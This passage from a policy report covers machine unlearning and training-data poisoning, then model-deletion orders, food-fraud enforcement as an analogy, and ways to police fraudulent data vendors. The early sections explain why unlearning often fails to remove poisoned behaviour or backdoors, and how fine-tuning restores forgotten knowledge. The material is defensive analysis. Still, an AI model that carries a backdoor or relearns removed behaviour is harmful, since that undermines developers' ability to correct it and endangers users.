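*Machine unlearning* tries to remove the influence of particular data without repeating the training. One simple method reverses the usual training step. If *L* measures the model's error on an unwanted example and ∇L is the direction in which its parameters θ would increase that error fastest, ordinary training makes the change

θ → θ − η∇L

where η again sets the size of the step. Unlearning by *gradient ascent* uses a plus sign instead, so the model gets worse at that example. This can damage the rest of the model, so developers often train on examples they want to keep at the same time.

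Unlearning can be much faster than retraining. In tests on small image classifiers, *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) measured 701 seconds for retraining on one dataset, 60 seconds for its own method and 7.8 seconds for the fastest alternative. These figures may not apply to large language models.

Unlearning is much less reliable against poison. *Position* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers gave unlearning methods a set containing only poisoned examples. The methods often failed to remove the behaviour, across several kinds of attack and model. In practice, a developer may know only some of the poisoned examples. Schoepf and Foster designed a method for that situation, with an average accuracy loss of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method.

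Unlearned material can also come back. *BLADE* (2026) tested a new unlearning method on facts about invented authors. When a model with 3 billion parameters had to forget 1% of them, the method scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and preserved ability, and the next-best method scored 0.83. But a single pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten facts weakened both methods' results.

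*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why further training can bring back unlearned knowledge. A model represents a text internally as a long list of numbers, which vary mostly in a few dominant patterns. Unlearning mainly changes those patterns, and further training easily restores them. A method that targeted the minor patterns instead allowed significantly less of the knowledge to return.

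*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) had more success by training a new model, with random starting parameters, to imitate the unlearned one. The new model resisted relearning much better, but the developer had to train it from scratch. A variant that needs less compute adds random noise to the unlearned model and then repairs it by the same kind of imitation. More noise gave more resistance but generally required more training. These experiments concerned unwanted knowledge, so it is unclear how well the method removes backdoors.

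Relearning is a serious weakness in a model that anyone can download and fine-tune. It matters less for a model on the developer's own servers, unless the next crawl collects the same pages again. The choice of repair depends mostly on when the bad data entered and how much of it the developer can identify:

| Situation | Most suitable repair |
|---|---|
| Bad data entered only in a late stage, and an earlier checkpoint exists | Restart from the checkpoint without the whole suspect source |
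| Bad data is scattered through pretraining and could cause serious harm | Retire the model and retrain without the suspect sources |
| The model repeats a few unwanted facts or passages | Unlearning, with tests for relearning |
| Someone suspects a backdoor but can't find its source | Restrict what the model can do, and treat further clean training as an experiment |

### Orders to delete models

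Regulators can also require a company to delete a model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has done this in several cases involving personal data:

- **Cambridge Analytica, 2019.** The political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data through a personality quiz that falsely promised not to collect their names. The FTC ordered it to delete the data and any work product, including algorithms, that came from it even in part. The company had already filed for bankruptcy.
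- **Everalbum, 2021.** The photo-storage company used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition and kept pictures after people had closed their accounts. It had to delete the face recognition models as well as the pictures.
- **WW, 2022.** The company formerly called Weight Watchers collected children's data through its Kurbo app without proper parental consent. It paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it.

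These orders take away what a company gained from the data, whereas an order to delete only the data would let it keep the trained model. But the systems had narrow purposes, and none of the three companies fought the order in court. No public order seems to have forced a company to delete a large general-purpose model. The *Bartz* settlement required Anthropic to destroy its pirated files but not the models trained on books. The New York Times asked the court to order the destruction of models in its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft.

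A rule covering anything derived "in part" from the wrong data would be hard to apply to such a model, because one improperly obtained page could require its deletion even if thousands of other sources were lawful. A court might prefer damages, or give the developer time to train a replacement. The developer would have a stronger case for a narrower order if its records showed which models used the data and which checkpoints predated it. Deleting the model would not remove copies that others had downloaded or later models trained on its answers.

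### A response procedure

Combining the food and data cases suggests the following order:

| Step | Action | Record needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop new training on the suspect data. If the model could do harm, restrict it or return to an older version. | Names of people with authority to stop a run, and a tested older model |
| 2 | Preserve evidence in a sealed copy. For suspected abuse images, follow the law on reporting and storage instead of making copies. | Hashes and original deliveries |
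| 3 | Identify the affected source, delivery and dates, starting with a wide definition. | Supplier manifests and page addresses |
| 4 | Find every dataset and model that used the material, including models trained on another model's answers. | A log linking each dataset version to each training run |
| 5 | Tell the supplier, downstream users and any relevant authority, with a safe way to find and delete copies. | Contact list and draft notices |
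| 6 | Search again for related material, then clean the data. | Samples kept from earlier deliveries |
| 7 | Choose a repair and test the result for the original fault, lost abilities and relearning. | Checkpoints, training order, seeds and settings |
| 8 | Publish what changed, and correct the fault that let the material in. | Decision log |

Steps 1 and 5 may have to happen within hours, before anyone knows the full extent of the problem. If the supplier itself is under suspicion, the developer should secure the evidence before contacting it.

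Developers can practise the procedure by picking a random record and timing the search for every model trained on it. The Food Standards Agency held 30 exercises in 2025/26, involving more than 800 staff. A data team could start with one record and one afternoon, and would probably find gaps in its training logs.

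## Investigating and punishing data fraud

A developer that finds fraud in its training data should report it, but no public body seems to focus mainly on data fraud. A British food company that finds fraud can call the National Food Crime Unit, which the government set up in 2015 after the Elliott Review. The unit's ten years of work show what specialist investigators can do and how hard it is to tell whether they reduce fraud.

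### How the National Food Crime Unit works

The unit belongs to the Food Standards Agency and covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland. (Scotland has its own.) It takes on serious fraud, judging seriousness by the planning involved, the area affected and the harm done. It passes reports of less serious fraud to local councils, whose officers inspect food businesses.

Analysts set the unit's priorities from the intelligence it receives. Johnson and Quinn write that dairy became a priority in 2025, after reports of adulterated premium cheese and signs of financial pressure on dairy suppliers. The analysts also study specific questions, such as what was driving fraud in herbs and spices. To answer that question, the unit, councils and companies sampled products, and the results led to an industry alert and to investigations of products that failed. One of the unit's two alerts in 2025 was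 about saffron adulterated with dye, and the other was the warning about forged laboratory certificates.

In November 2025 the unit began training auditors, starting with 30 people who inspect food businesses for assurance schemes. Board minutes from the Food Standards Agency (2025) record that auditors had already spotted falsified training certificates and changed how they worked. This result is small but promising, given that audits failed to prevent the horsemeat scandal.

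Until 2025 the unit had to ask the police or other partners to apply for search warrants, seize evidence and supervise interviews with arrested suspects. Food Safety News' *Food fraud unit secures enhanced powers* (2025) reports that this delayed investigations. In May 2025 the unit's officers gained the power to do these things themselves, though they still can't arrest anyone.

By November they had used the new powers 13 times in four operations. In one case they obtained a production order, which forces someone to hand over records, within two days of receiving intelligence. The process had taken two weeks when it depended on the police. Speed would probably matter even more in a data case, because a vendor can delete its task logs in seconds.

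### What the results show

Johnson and Quinn report that four people and a business were convicted of putting meat unfit for human consumption back into the food chain. The four received prison sentences totalling more than eight years, and investigators obtained an order freezing £600,000 of one defendant's assets. In January 2026 a court jailed another man for two and a half years for handling stolen poultry worth over £500,000. Thomas (2026) notes that the case involved impersonating legitimate food businesses to obtain deliveries from overseas.

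The unit also led an operation that removed 16 tonnes of misdescribed basmati rice from the market and resulted in five arrests. The case began when one of its officers, while promoting ways to report fraud, met someone who hadn't known the unit existed. In August, *Over 33 tonnes of suspected illegal food products seized* (Grylls, 2026) reported an operation that intercepted more than 33 tonnes of frozen food and led to one arrest.

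The food case most like data fraud is Thomas Robinson's tea fraud in Scotland. According to Food Standards Scotland's *SFCIU Annual Report* (2026), he sold imported tea as Scottish-grown between 2014 and 2019, with the help of invented academic qualifications and tea awards. A data vendor that sells chatbot answers as the work of invented experts would be committing much the same fraud. Robinson defrauded his customers of more than £550,000, and a court jailed him for three and a half years in June 2025, about six years after the fraud ended. Proceedings to recover the money were still pending in 2026.

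These cases show that specialists can find and convict fraudsters, but not how much fraud exists or whether it is falling. The unit counts "national disruptions", which directly affect serious organised food crime, and lesser "outcomes". For 2025/26 it raised its targets from 55 to 60 disruptions and from 80 to 130 outcomes. Elliott, who had recommended creating the unit, cited the higher figures as proof of its growing capability, but Johnson and Quinn give them as targets that the unit was on track to meet.

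Even 60 confirmed disruptions would be weak evidence of how much fraud exists. The unit might have stopped 60 of 600 criminal schemes or 60 of 6,000. The count could also rise while fraud fell, if better publicity brought in more reports.

*The cost of food fraud in the UK* (Shepherd, Button and colleagues, 2026) estimates the annual cost at between £0.4 billion and £2 billion. An earlier study for the Food Standards Agency gave almost the same range, equal to 0.07% to 0.33% of the food industry's turnover. Food Standards Scotland quotes only the top of that range, "around £1.96 billion", although it also says current reporting underestimates food crime.

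Shepherd and colleagues think food fraud is less common than other kinds of fraud, and suggest that the industry's overlapping quality controls keep dishonest traders out. If they are right, buyers' checks may prevent more fraud than prosecutions do. But prosecutions may still pay for themselves. The University of Portsmouth's *Food fraud costs UK economy up to £2 billion a year* (2026) gives a possible return of more than 400%, based on the cases its researchers analysed. Cases that reach court are probably larger and clearer than most, so a new unit shouldn't count on the same return.

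Random sampling would measure fraud better. If inspectors tested 1,000 randomly chosen products and found 20 misdescribed, the true rate would be about 2%, give or take 0.9 percentage points. Repeating this every year would show whether the rate was changing. Targeting suspicious products catches more fraud per test but can't show whether the overall rate is changing.

### Falling sampling and slow courts

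Investigators need a steady supply of samples, but councils have cut back. *Local authority performance update* (Barnhouse, 2026) reports that food hygiene sampling fell by 14% in 2024/25 and rose by only 1.9% the following year, leaving it about 12% below its earlier level. In the latest figures, 47 English councils took no hygiene samples. Councils blamed a lack of resources and competing priorities.

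Those figures concern hygiene rather than authenticity. For food standards, which include labelling and composition, the agency could not give its board reliable figures for England or Northern Ireland. It had just introduced a new reporting system, and almost all the detailed returns failed the system's automatic checks because of missing fields, wrong dates or unsupported file formats. Anyone introducing a standard manifest for training data should expect similar problems and test it with a few suppliers first.

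The agency cannot control court delays, and its board recorded its frustration with them. Board members also asked whether more could be done to help magistrates understand how serious food crime is. Similar delays would weaken the deterrent against data fraud, because a vendor that cheated in 2026 might not face a verdict until its customers had replaced the affected models several times.

Italy's central inspectorate for food fraud, ICQRF, has both inspectors and laboratories, so it relies less on local councils for samples than the British unit does. The two signed a memorandum of understanding in 2025, after workshops in both countries identified common threats. The EU's Agri-Food Fraud Network is a looser arrangement through which national authorities exchange information and ask one another for help. It doesn't prosecute anyone, but a data investigator would need something like it,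 because the worker, the vendor and the buyer may all be in different countries.

### How competing food companies share test results

A food company that finds a suspicious ingredient has little reason to tell its competitors and may fear bad publicity if it does. In 2015 large British companies set up the Food Industry Intelligence Network to address this problem. According to Food Manufacture's *‘Safe haven’ for sharing food fraud intelligence* (2017), the network had 21 members at the time, including the rival supermarkets Tesco, Sainsbury's, Asda and Morrisons.

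The original arrangement worked as follows:

1. Each company tested its products and ingredients, or traced them through the supply chain.
2. It sent the results to a law firm, Eversheds.
3. Eversheds removed the company's name and combined the results with those of other members.
4. Members received a report every quarter. FoodNavigator's *Industry network strives for targeted authenticity approach* (2017) adds that the research company Campden BRI took on the analysis.

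A company whose own oregano had always passed could therefore learn that other companies' oregano was failing, without anyone publicly admitting a problem. The network also exchanges information with the National Food Crime Unit and the Scottish and Irish food agencies, according to Public Sector Catering.

The technology company Creme Global now runs the database. The company's *Protecting the integrity of your food supply chain* reports more than 60 members and more than 50,000 tests a year. It also says the network has measurably improved fraud detection, but gives no measurement, and Creme Global has a commercial interest in the claim. The pooled results cover only what members choose to test. Elliott, who sits on the network's board, told Public Sector Catering that he wanted more members from sectors such as alcoholic drinks, which he considered highly vulnerable to fraud.

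Onarinde and colleagues praise networks of this kind but want data to reach the National Food Crime Unit in real time. Quarterly reports are too slow for emergencies, so the Food Standards Agency has a voluntary forum for them, where an independent organisation convenes the affected brand owners and the agency's incident manager. If one company declines to join, the others can agree to meet without it. AI developers could have used such a forum after the Mercor breach, which affected several competitors.

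### What AI developers would need

A similar network for training data would be most useful for combining evidence that is too weak for any one developer to act on. Suppose a tenth of vendors sell machine-written work as human-written, and a dishonest vendor cheats all its customers. Each developer has a test that flags 40% of dishonest vendors and 10% of honest ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. One flag raises the probability of fraud to only 31%. If four developers independently test the same vendor and all flag it, the combined ratio is 4⁴ = 256, and the probability is about 97%.

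The network would also have to collect clean results, because it would accuse too many vendors if it collected only failures. A clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67. If six other developers had tested the same vendor and found nothing, the combined ratio would fall to 256 × 0.67⁶, or about 22, and the probability to 71%. Members would also need to report which detector they used, because four developers with the same detector may all make the same mistake.

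The host could also check for double selling. Members could send it fingerprints of short passages from data sold to them as exclusive, and it would notify two members only if their fingerprints matched. Short passages are harder to disguise than whole files, though a vendor could still paraphrase them.

Anonymity would be harder to protect than in the food industry. There are only a handful of large AI developers, so a member might guess who reported a problem from the subject of the data alone. The network could admit universities, smaller AI companies and businesses that fine-tune models, and withhold any result that came from fewer than, say, five members. That rule would sometimes hide a real fraud that only two members had seen, so the host should be able to ask those members privately whether they want to share their findings with each other.

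Competition law is another constraint, because developers that discuss prices or agree to stop using a vendor could break it. Each member should therefore decide for itself whether to use a vendor, and a vendor that the network identifies to members should get a chance to reply. The Food Standards Agency's *Food data trust* sets out a framework for agreeing in advance how competing companies may use shared information, which could serve as a starting point.

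The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, is a possible host. Its members have already agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. But a body that the largest buyers control might not seem neutral to vendors or small developers, so a law firm or research institute may be a better choice.

### Who can act on data fraud now

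Existing law already covers most data fraud, though different bodies deal with different parts of it:

| Who acts | When they can act | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Civil courts | A supplier breaks a contract or lies to win one, or someone infringes copyright | The victim has to discover the problem and pay for the case |
| Police and prosecutors | Someone dishonestly makes a false statement for gain | They need proof of dishonesty and have many other frauds to investigate |
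| Consumer protection agencies | A company deceives customers or treats them unfairly | Their usual concern is the public rather than large business buyers |
| Privacy regulators | The data include personal information | They have no role if a false label concerns only authorship or copyright |
| The EU's AI Office | A developer breaks the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Its powers reach developers, not ordinary data vendors |

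In England and Wales, fraud by false representation carries up to ten years in prison, and wire fraud in the United States usually carries up to 20. Since September 2025, a large company in Britain can also be guilty of failing to prevent fraud if an employee, agent or other person providing services for it commits fraud for its benefit. The company has a defence if it took reasonable steps to prevent the fraud. A large data vendor could therefore be liable when a subcontractor invents experts' credentials to help the vendor win business, even if the vendor's directors knew nothing about it.

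Data poisoning is harder to prosecute. An intruder who alters a vendor's files probably breaks computer misuse law. Someone who puts false text on their own website for crawlers to find has sold nothing and entered nobody's system, so it is less clear what offence they have committed.

Regulators have mostly dealt with how developers obtain and use data, for instance through US orders to delete models. There seems to be no public record of a vendor being prosecuted for selling falsely described training data.

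### Disclosure laws in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act is one of two laws that require developers to describe their training data. A company that offers a general-purpose model must publish a summary on an official form. The form covers public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, along with how the developer respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. For scraped data, the developer lists the top 10% of web domains by content taken. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

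The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and fine developers, including for misleading answers, up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amendments to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 did not remove this duty and mainly concerned other matters, such as delaying the rules for high-risk systems. No fine over a summary seems to be public, but the Commission has had the power to impose one for only four months.

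California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that developers have released to Californians since the start of 2022, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence uses. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training data that includes:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the number and types of data points, in general terms
- whether the data include copyrighted or personal material
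- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- when the data were collected and first used
- whether the developer used synthetic data

AB 2013 doesn't set a penalty, so the state would presumably have to rely on its general law against unfair business practices. In the first important case, xAI, the developer of Grok, sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law would expose its trade secrets and force it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case was pending, partly because xAI had described the secrets at risk only in general terms.

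Neither law is likely to expose a dishonest supplier. A developer can report in good faith that it bought expert answers because it believed a vendor's lie about who wrote them. The EU form doesn't require it to name a private dataset unless the dataset is already publicly known, and a poisoned page on a small website would fall outside the top 10% of domains. The laws help more indirectly, because a developer that must publish a summary, and can be punished for a misleading one, has a better reason to ask its suppliers for proper records.

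### Whether ordinary law is enough

There is a good case for leaving data fraud to contracts and existing fraud law. A family that buys a frozen lasagne can't test it for horsemeat or negotiate with the factory, but large AI developers can employ auditors, demand records and withhold payment. They can also agree fixed damages in advance, so they don't have to prove what a false label did to a model. Taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should pay to police the suppliers of some of the world's richest companies. Nobody has measured how common fraud is among vendors of expert data, so a new enforcement body might have little to do.

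This argument is strongest for a dispute between one vendor and one large buyer, and weaker when the buyer prefers to keep quiet. QK Meats kept quiet about the horse DNA it found in 2012, which left its supplier free to sell to someone else. A developer also has reasons to keep quiet, because a public case could reveal its sources, worry its investors and attract copyright claims. Contracts also do little for people who are not party to them, such as an author whose book a broker sold under an invented licence, or a patient who gets bad advice from a poisoned model.

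Lying to sell data is already illegal, so new offences would not solve these problems. The main thing the law lacks is a way to combine scattered evidence and get records from suppliers quickly.

### Three designs for enforcement

A government could create a dedicated data crime unit or give existing agencies more powers. The industry could also set up a clearing house along the lines of the food network. They differ as follows:

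| | Data crime unit | Added powers for existing agencies | Industry clearing house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | One country, with new agreements needed abroad | One country or the EU, with some agreements already in place | Wherever its members buy data |
| Expertise | Deep, if enough cases arrive to keep specialists busy | Strong on fraud, but short of people who understand training data | Strong on data, weak on criminal investigation |
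| Access to evidence | Could compel vendors and payment companies to produce records | The same, if the law extends to data suppliers | Only what members and vendors agree to provide |
| Cost | High, even in years with few cases | Moderate, mainly technical staff and training | Low for the public, but fees could exclude small companies |

A dedicated unit would be premature. The British food unit watches a whole national food industry, yet it used its new powers in only four operations in about six months. A data unit would start with fewer known cases and might struggle to keep good technical staff.

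A clearing house could start soonest, because it needs no legislation and can work across borders. But it can't force a vendor to show its payroll, and its members may have conflicts of interest. Meta, for example, has invested about $14 billion in Scale AI, one of the main data vendors, so other AI developers that compete with Meta might doubt Meta's reports about other vendors.

The best combination is probably a clearing house and a small specialist team within one existing agency in each country. From the start, the agency should be able to get a court order for a data supplier's task logs and payment records. The food unit waited ten years for comparable powers, and the delay seems to have mattered, because the unit got a production order more quickly once it had them.

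The agency should also offer and advertise a confidential way for data workers to report fraud. Workers often know about cheating before the buyer does, as Cox's interviews with OpenAI's contractors showed. The rice case began with someone who hadn't known whom to tell. If the specialist team received more credible reports than it could handle, the government would have evidence that a separate unit was needed.

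The clearing house could supply the other missing evidence by asking each member to test a few randomly chosen deliveries every year and publishing only the combined result. If members tested 1,000 deliveries a year between them, the clearing house could estimate a fraud rate of around 2% to within a percentage point, after correcting for test errors. Britain still has no comparable estimate for food fraud.
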